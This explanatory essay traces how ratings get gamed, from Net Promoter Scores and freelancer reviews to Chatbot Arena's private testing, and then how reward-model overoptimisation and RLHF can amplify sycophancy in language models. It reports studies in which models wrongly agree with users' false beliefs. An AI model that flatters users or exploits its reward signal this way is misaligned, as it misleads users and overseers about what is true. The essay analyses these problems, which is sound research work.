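In 2003 Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company, proposed that companies ask customers one question: "How likely are you, from 0 to 10, to recommend us to a friend?" Customers who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", those who answer 7 or 8 are "passives", and the rest are "detractors". The Net Promoter Score (NPS) is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. If 200 customers answer and 90 are promoters, 70 passives and 40 detractors, the score is 45 − 20 = 25.

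The cut-offs discard a lot of information. If 20 of those customers move from 0 to 6, the score stays at 25, although their experience must have improved a lot. If 20 others move from 8 to 9, it rises to 35. A manager who only wants a higher score therefore has a reason to neglect the least satisfied customers and concentrate on those who already give a 7 or 8.

Reichheld argued that the Net Promoter Score (NPS) predicted a company's growth better than other survey measures, including ordinary satisfaction. His evidence for prediction was weak, because he compared scores gathered from 2001 onwards with growth measured from 1999. In 2007 Timothy Keiningham and colleagues tested the claim using more than 15,500 interviews about 21 Norwegian firms, along with American satisfaction data from industries that Reichheld had used as examples, and did not find NPS clearly superior. MeasuringU, a usability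 research firm, reads their results as showing that NPS correlates highly with satisfaction and is sometimes, but not always, the best predictor of growth. It also points out that both analyses included only a few companies in each industry. With five companies, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant, so neither analysis could have shown much about which measure predicts growth best.

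*Net Promoter 3.0* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), by Reichheld, Darci Darnell and Maureen Burns, reports that 11 public companies Reichheld had earlier singled out as NPS leaders had a median shareholder return five times the US median over the previous decade. Companies that a consultant picks out as exemplary are probably well run in other ways too, which could also explain the returns.

The Norwegian interviews came from a national survey, in which no employee had a bonus at stake. Even if NPS predicts growth under those conditions, it may stop doing so once a company pays people to raise it. Reichheld and his co-authors say that when firms linked scores to the bonuses of frontline staff, the staff came to care more about the score than about serving customers. Some staff pleaded ("I'll lose my job if you don't rate me a 10"), some offered free oil changes for a 10, and some firms never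 surveyed customers whose insurance claims they had denied.

These tricks can be very effective. The table applies two of them to the 200 customers above, with invented numbers.

| | Promoters | Passives | Detractors | NPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone answers honestly | 90 | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Staff persuade 30 passives to give a 10 | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The firm leaves out 30 customers with denied claims (25 detractors, 5 passives) | 90 | 65 | 15 | 44 |

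Service doesn't improve in any row of the table. In the last row, all the respondents answer truthfully, so questioning them more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem. An outsider would need to know which customers the firm surveyed and how many replied, and the 2021 article criticizes companies that report their scores to investors for rarely disclosing this.

The article blames inexperienced practitioners, a convenient explanation for Reichheld, who invented the score, and it doesn't estimate how common the gaming is. Still, he acknowledges the problem despite having a strong incentive to play it down. By his own account, two-thirds of the 1,000 largest American companies use NPS.

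His remedy is a second measure, "earned growth", based on audited revenue from all customers. Forrester's *Earned Growth* explains that it combines the revenue a company keeps from last year's customers with the revenue from new customers who came because someone recommended the company. The first part is much harder to fake than a survey, but the second is less reliable because the company has to find out why each new customer came. Goodman, who had complained of the same abuses, objects in *NPS and customer experience* that earned growth leaves some of the worst practical problems with NPS unsolved. Also, by the time revenue shows that customers have left, the company's chance to do something about it has usually long passed.

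### Five stars for everyone

Ratings can rise even when nobody pleads for a high score, because raters don't want to harm the person they're rating. *Reputation Inflation*, by Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden, documents this in an online market where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. Public ratings rose for years, until most were close to the maximum.

Their explanation is that when most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating may lose someone future work. Many employers are reluctant to do that to a person whose work was acceptable, so they give five. This raises the average, which makes four stars look worse and puts more pressure on the next employer to give five.

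Filippas and colleagues could check whether the freelancers had simply improved, because the market had also started asking employers for private feedback that freelancers wouldn't see. The private scores did not rise with the public ones, and some employers who reported dissatisfaction privately still left high public ratings. After the market later began showing a summary of the private scores to employers who were hiring, those scores began to inflate too. Employers had apparently been candid in private because their scores couldn't hurt the freelancers.

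Ratings are similarly high in other markets. According to *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021), the median eBay seller has 100% positive feedback, and even a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21%. Nearly 90% of Uber trips in Chicago in early 2017 got five stars. The paper cites fear as another cause besides kindness, since some sellers threaten to retaliate against buyers who leave bad reviews.

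Inflated ratings make good and bad sellers harder to tell apart because their scores move closer together near the top of the scale. Suppose a good driver gets five stars on 70% of trips and a poor one on 40%. About 20 ratings of each are enough to make the gap twice its standard error, a common standard for telling two averages apart. After inflation, the good driver gets five stars on 95% of trips and the poor one on 88%, though the difference in their service hasn't changed. It now takes about 125 ratings of each to meet the same standard, so a passenger comparing two new drivers learns almost nothing from their scores.

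People who rate an AI model are under less of this pressure, since a thumbs down costs nobody a job.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena, which a group from UC Berkeley launched in 2023, avoids both problems. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Voters don't learn the models' names until afterwards, so an AI company can't plead with them for a favourable vote. The votes can't all become more favourable over time either, because a vote for one model counts against the other.

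Chatbot Arena also seemed to avoid the trouble with static benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) explains that the Arena became popular when multiple-choice tests no longer resembled what people used chatbots for. Visitors bring new questions every day, so there is no fixed set of answers to leak.

The simplest ranking would count how often each model wins, but that would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to build reward models, to all the votes at once. On its scale, model A with score $R_A$ beats model B with score $R_B$ with probability

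$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. The prediction is reliable only if preferences carry over from one pair to the next in this way, enough shared opponents connect the models, and the votes behind each score are a fair sample.

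### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues argued that the samples were unfair. They combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and thought the site was showing those models to voters too rarely. They disclosed this conflict of interest.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. A company could enter unreleased versions of a model under invented names, see how they scored, and publish only the one it preferred. They found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. The Decoder gives 7 for Amazon from the same data. Companies with more entries also received more of the visitors' questions, which are useful as training data.

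Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, as when a team ships the best-rated of 20 product versions. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much variation between versions the simulation assumed. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in.

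Both could be right, because they largely estimate different things. If all 50 entries are the same model, their scores differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 scores will be too high by about 2.25 standard errors on average, or 14 points. Ties make the scores a little less noisy, so LMArena's 11 is about what luck alone would produce. But a company that enters 27 versions will make them different. If voters truly prefer one version, choosing it can gain much more than 11 points, and the gain will persist in new votes.

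LMArena sees nothing wrong with that, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That argument holds only if the version voters like most is also the most useful, not just the most flattering.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only noise, but a company that can publish the better of two noisy scores still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Those intervals also overlap slightly, and this is only one pair, so the result is suggestive at best.

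LMArena also disputed the charge of favouritism. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test models privately, and that large companies entered more versions because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and an experimental version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that users noticed the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers.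 In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

The ordinary version did much worse when LMArena tested it. AiNews reports that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Meta's partial defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the customised version experimental and that the rules did not expressly forbid such versions.

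Visitors preferred the experimental model's answers, and nothing suggests that anyone faked a vote. In a narrow sense, the score measured their satisfaction accurately, but it had two faults. It was for a different model from the one people could download, which a rule can fix. Friendlier, longer answers could also lift a model above rivals that may have been more capable.

### Correcting for style

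The operators had been working on that second problem since 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group then running the site, added the visible style of the two answers to the formula. In simplified form, the probability that A wins becomes

$$\sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big),$$

where $s$ measures some feature of style, such as length or the amount of bold text, and $\gamma$ is how much voters reward it, which the site estimates from the votes. The scores $r$ then compare models as if they wrote in the same style. For example, suppose a model's answers are usually long enough to make the last term 0.3. It would win 57% of votes against an equally good rival, and without the correction this would look like a lead of about 52 points. When LMSYS applied the correction, GPT-4o mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, which matched what many users had been saying about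 them.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. The main difficulty, which the operators acknowledge, is that the analysis is observational, and positive answers may also tend to be better. Length has the same problem. An answer may be longer because it is padded or because it covers a case the other missed, and a single $\gamma$ treats both alike. The effects also vary with the task. In August 2025 the operators found that style worked differently in web search and went back to the uncorrected formula there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

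This kind of correction can remove only the influence of features that someone has thought of and can count, such as emoji. A confident false statement has no countable feature that marks it as false, and a voter who doesn't know the answer may prefer it to an honest admission of doubt.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The site, now called Arena, has become more important to the AI industry. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment depended on its scores. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that by June 2026 every major AI lab used the site, and its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The natural customers for this service are the companies that Arena ranks. This gives outsiders more reason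 to check the rankings, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

Arena has changed many of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a company that gives Arena early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if it doesn't. The score of a privately tested model stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release. Arena also discards votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary and limits how often the most common prompts count, which removed about 10% of votes when it tightened the filter in July 2025. In May 2026 it reported another bias, that voters in one new format favoured the answer on the left, and added a correction.

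Companies can still test several private versions and publish one. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena did neither.

The scores at the top are now so close that they are little help in choosing a model. 凤凰网科技 reported that in the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, give or take 5, and the whole top ten was above 1492. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the leaderboard four months before Fable 5, was two points behind it. The leading models may be about equally good at what visitors ask, or they may differ in ways that visitors can't see from two answers on a screen. If they do differ in such ways, more votes won't reveal the differences.

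Arena, which began as an alternative to automated benchmarks, seems to have concluded that votes aren't enough to rank agents. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard that uses automated measures of behaviour in real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent makes, express disapproval, or ask it to try again. One score, for "steerability", recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while one that got things right the first time earned none. Arena rewrote this score in September. In October it rewrote the score for recovering from failed commands, which had the same flaw, and began using a language model to detect failures.

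### Which safeguards helped

In all three cases, someone found a way to raise the score that was easier than serving people better, and the method depended on what they controlled. A car dealer can choose whom to survey and talk to them beforehand. A freelancer can't choose the raters but benefits from their reluctance to do harm. An AI company on Arena has no contact with the voters and can influence them only through its answers. Anonymous voting ruled out pleading and pity, so companies worked on style and selection instead.

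The best-supported safeguard is to collect some ratings that have no consequences for the person rated. The freelance market provided a largely unplanned test of this, since its private scores stayed candid until employers could use them in hiring. This safeguard is also the hardest to keep, because candid ratings are the ones a company most wants to use. Separating bonuses from NPS follows the same logic, but Reichheld and his co-authors support it with anecdotes and don't compare firms that separated the two with firms that didn't.

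Fresh votes after release correct well for luck, but not for a model that people like for the wrong reasons. Style corrections are meant to address that problem, and they do change the ranking, but the new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Checking its accuracy would require comparing it with results that don't depend on votes.

Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every private score. Readers could then see how many versions a company had tried and how far apart they scored, and could discount a score that was the best of 27, which they can't do when the other 26 are secret. Companies could still select the version that voters like most.

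## Preference data as a training target

A company can enter 27 versions of a model in Arena and publish the one voters like best. Training on preference data also selects for what people like, but it acts on every response the model might write, and it can continue for thousands of steps without further human judgments. A preference too slight to notice in a single vote can therefore change how the model usually behaves.

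### From choices to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. The developer adjusts it until its scores, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Each recorded choice has a probability of $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the winner's score and $r_l$ the loser's. Training reduces the average, over all comparisons, of

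$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

If the reward model scores the winner 0.2 and the loser 0.5, it assigns a 43% probability to the annotator's choice. Training therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The strength of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice, here 57%. If the model had assigned 95% to the annotator's choice, the adjustment would be less than a tenth as strong.

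When annotators disagree, training settles on a gap between the scores that matches how often they choose each response. If 60% of them choose response A over response B, the scores stop changing when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.6$, a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

The reward model scores responses that nobody has read by relying on features they share with the responses in its training data. Nobody checks whether those features still indicate quality in the new responses.

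### Training against the scores

When developers train the main model against these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty containing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's responses differ from the starting model's. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it is measured in nats. The strength of optimisation is $\beta$, and the penalty counts less as $\beta$ increases.

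This problem has an exact solution. The ideal trained model writes response $y$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At strength 1, one extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and at strength 3 it makes it 20 times as likely. Real training only approximates this.

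A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model on it, by generating $N$ responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-$N$ sampling and often use it in experiments, because raising $N$ increases the optimization pressure in a controlled way. The usual formula for the KL divergence between the selected responses and the starting model is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

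### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before the scores stop being meaningful. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the preferred response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the large one's scores changed.

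The large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the small model's scores kept rising. For best-of-N, the true gain followed a simple formula,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone altogether at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to $N$ = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to $N$ = 60,000, and it held. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$.

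Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. Error makes the top-scoring response look better than it is, just as it does for the best-rated of 20 product versions, but under ordinary assumptions choosing a higher score still helps a little on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's data. If the reward model has learned to favour length, for instance, optimisation produces answers far longer than any annotator saw, where extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen models trained in a similar way write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

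Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, although reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty was less useful than its popularity suggests, because in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early. This result may depend on the settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, even though these skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

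Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more preference data helps. They derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing more divergence helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, and beyond that the developer risks overoptimisation. They tested the effect of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain followed the square root of $\log M$ very closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Returns diminish sharply in either case. Five hundred times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and doubling the value it has at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

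All three studies treat one model's judgement as the truth and measure how far optimisation departs from it. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, since annotators may choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. More data makes the reward model better at predicting annotators' choices, but it does not correct mistakes that the annotators share.

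### When optimisation increases a behaviour

The second gap is the subject of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). To isolate it, they assume away the first, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model free to fit any pattern in them, and exact optimisation. Their main result applies to any behaviour that a response can show. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the model agrees is then

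$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}.$$

The formula for the ideal trained model gives the new rate of agreement as the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is always positive, optimisation makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing responses from the starting model have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than the rest. The same holds for any other behaviour, and for rewards built from either thumbs-up signals or annotators' choices.

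For example, suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. Annotators prefer agreement 60 to 40, so agreeing responses score 0.405 higher, and nothing else affects the score. Each unit of optimisation strength multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.405}$, or 1.5. At strength 1 the rate becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1.5}{0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7} = 39\%.$$

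| Optimisation strength | Annotators prefer agreement 60 to 40 | Annotators prefer correction 55 to 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 26% |
| 3 | 59% | 19% |
| 5 | 76% | 14% |

At strength 1, the trained model agrees less often than the annotators would like. At strength 5, it agrees far more than 60% of the time, although the annotators' opinions haven't changed. The reward model matches the annotators' preferences exactly, so this isn't overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense. If the annotators' preference drops modestly, from 60% to 45%, the same training halves agreement.

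Strength has no universal scale, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the divergence is easier to compare between systems. Going from 30% to 76% takes about 0.46 nats, which is between the divergences of best-of-3 and best-of-4 sampling. A limit on divergence that is strict enough to prevent overoptimisation could therefore easily allow this increase.

Optimisation produces less agreement when the starting model nearly always corrects the user. If that model agrees 1% of the time, the 60–40 preference raises agreement to only 7% at strength 5.

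The direction of the effect can also reverse as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 5. Corrections average only 0.25, so weak optimisation, at strength 0.3, raises agreement from 30% to 33%. By strength 1, the excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to 12%. Average scores are therefore enough to predict the effect of weak optimisation, but not necessarily of strong optimisation.

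### Testing public reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often real reward models score agreement above correction. Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all built from human comparisons. The prompts were mostly factual questions with some pressure added. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate.

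The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and results were similar across the three reward models despite their different sizes. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so gentle optimisation should make a model less sycophantic there.

A best-of-$N$ experiment supported both halves of this prediction. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether the scores had favoured agreement or correction, then sampled $N$ responses to each prompt from a different language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. After reinforcement learning, that language model was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts.

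The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. The instructions to support the user probably also made the responses warmer and less hedged, and the reward models may have been scoring the tone. Some prompts hardly involve a false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. AI companies also often use much larger private reward models, which may be better at recognising a good correction.

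### Whether people prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. To see whether human feedback could be responsible, they took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature affected the annotator's choice when the others were equal.

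Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so annotators had at most a mild preference for agreement. The 23 features together predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset, so the features probably covered most of what the reward model could detect.

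Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A response that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison somewhat favored agreement, because each agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar reward model, while the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

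Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give biased feedback on their arguments. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too. The covariance theorem would lead us to expect mixed results, since the reward can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

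### Meta's study of three datasets

When most users in a preference dataset are right, the data rewards agreement for a good reason. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate justified agreement from unjustified agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid, rate each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and flag inappropriate agreement, meaning a response that fails to challenge a claim when it should. On 299 test cases, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time, and every error was a flag that the humans would not have given.

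The three datasets record the choices of different groups of people. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to the site. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, and the dataset's purpose is to capture a range of values.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
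| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these gaps are weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. On valid factual claims, for example, the gap was +14.5% in HH-RLHF and +14.2% in Chatbot Arena. They think this undermines the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally like agreement.

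The datasets diverged when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer much more often (a gap of +23.4%), even though this is probably where agreement did the most harm. The gap was +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The table includes any slice with more than 100 comparisons. With only about 100, a gap is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, so small differences between slices mean little.

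Who judged the responses may explain part of the contrast. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because people who hold a false belief tend to choose the response that shares it. Arena's high figure is consistent with this, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. But Arena also had the largest share of users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement, and its votes usually compare two different models, which differ in more than agreeableness. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by varying only who does the judging.

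Sharma's and Meta's findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both teams found a mild preference for agreement in HH-RLHF. Meta also found almost no such preference in another group answering in another setting, so the preference varies. Meta didn't train any models on the three datasets, so its study didn't measure how much sycophancy a mild preference would produce.

### How a weak preference can have a strong effect

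The gaps in Meta's table partly reflect how often the two responses were equally agreeable. A reward model learns nothing about the value of agreement from these ties. When one response was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A gap of about 10% can therefore reflect nearly the same preference as the 60 to 40 split in the example above if many of the comparisons are ties.

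The same calculation can be done for inappropriate agreement, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues report gaps of only 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points. The table below includes only the pairs in which exactly one response agreed inappropriately. The last column shows the results of the formula from the earlier example for a model that starts at 30%.

| Dataset | Gap in inappropriate agreement | People chose the inappropriate response | Rate at strength 5 |
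| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +2.3 points | 58% | about 67% |
| Chatbot Arena | +2.0 points | 55% | about 55% |
| Community Alignment | +0.1 points | 50% | about 32% |

These rates are only illustrations, because they assume that the reward model learns exactly this tilt and applies it to every prompt. The people may also have chosen the inappropriate response because it was clearer or more detailed. Still, a gap of 2 points in the data is compatible with a doubling of the behaviour. Sharma's upper limit, a preference of 56 to 44, would also nearly double the model's rate, from 30% to 59%.

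Optimisation can increase agreement just as much when other good qualities are also rewarded. Suppose a response earns reward both for agreeing and for being clear, and the two qualities are unrelated among the starting model's responses. Optimisation then increases each independently. Rewarding agreement is safe only if a quality associated with correcting the user, such as accuracy, earns enough reward to outweigh it.

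A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from annotators who were right every time. Suppose users' claims are true in 80% of the comparisons. Annotators prefer agreement 65 to 35 when the claim is true and correction 60 to 40 when it is false. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones learns the average,

$$0.8 \times 65\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 60\%,$$

in favour of agreement. It then applies this to the false claims as well, where strength 5 takes agreement from 30% to 76% against the annotators' own wishes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, though without numbers. It would also help explain why the Claude 2 reward model did worst on the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise.

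Real reward models can sometimes tell true from false, so their errors should be smaller than this. Developers need to know how a reward model behaves when the user is wrong, which an average over all comparisons doesn't show. Shapira and colleagues tested this by scoring agreeing and correcting responses to known false claims, which is much more informative than counting how often annotators chose the agreeable response.

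### Automated judges

Sycophancy can also enter training without any human preference for it. Many developers now have a language model judge responses against a written rubric, partly because this costs less than paying annotators. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such methods may avoid annotators' biases, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the rubric can also introduce sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics defined the value as agreement. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite.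 They then tested the copies on more than 3,000 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement.

After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to show the opposite values and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral rubric. The 3-point difference between the first two groups is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing, having been 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500. The largest difference for any value was 6 points, for supportiveness.

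The researchers had searched a list of 3,602 values for the 20 most likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they tried 20 at random, the differences went in both directions. But a well-meaning developer might well choose supportiveness and empathy, which were among the 20 they selected. Replacing annotators with an automated judge therefore doesn't remove the preference for agreement if the judge's rubric rewards agreement too.

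### User profiles

Meta's study also found a source of sycophancy that appears after training. Many assistants store information about a user and place it before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages tempting them to agree, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the messages' fictional author. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini.

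The extra text did not cause the increase in inappropriate agreement. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. A long conversation that revealed a person's character raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation was a different person's. Putting a long conversation between the matching profile and the question weakened the profile's effect but didn't remove it.

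This increase is larger than the 3 points from the judges' rubrics, but the two figures don't show which source matters more. They come from different models, and one measures the effect of adding a profile while the other measures the difference between two opposite kinds of training. The profiles were also synthetic and more explicit than much of what an assistant would remember about a real person.

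How strongly a profile sways a model may depend on how the developer trained it, which could explain why the models differ so much. Annotators can't reveal this weakness by comparing answers to a question asked without the profile. For preference data to discourage it, a developer would have to show annotators responses written with the profile in place and give them enough information to recognise when the user is wrong.

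## Live user feedback as a training signal

Live feedback covers situations that annotators rarely see, because users of a deployed product react to responses written for them, with their own stored profiles in place. But the person who presses thumbs up also asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes feedback more sycophantic. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, who co-wrote Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimisation, voicing the same suspicion.

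### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

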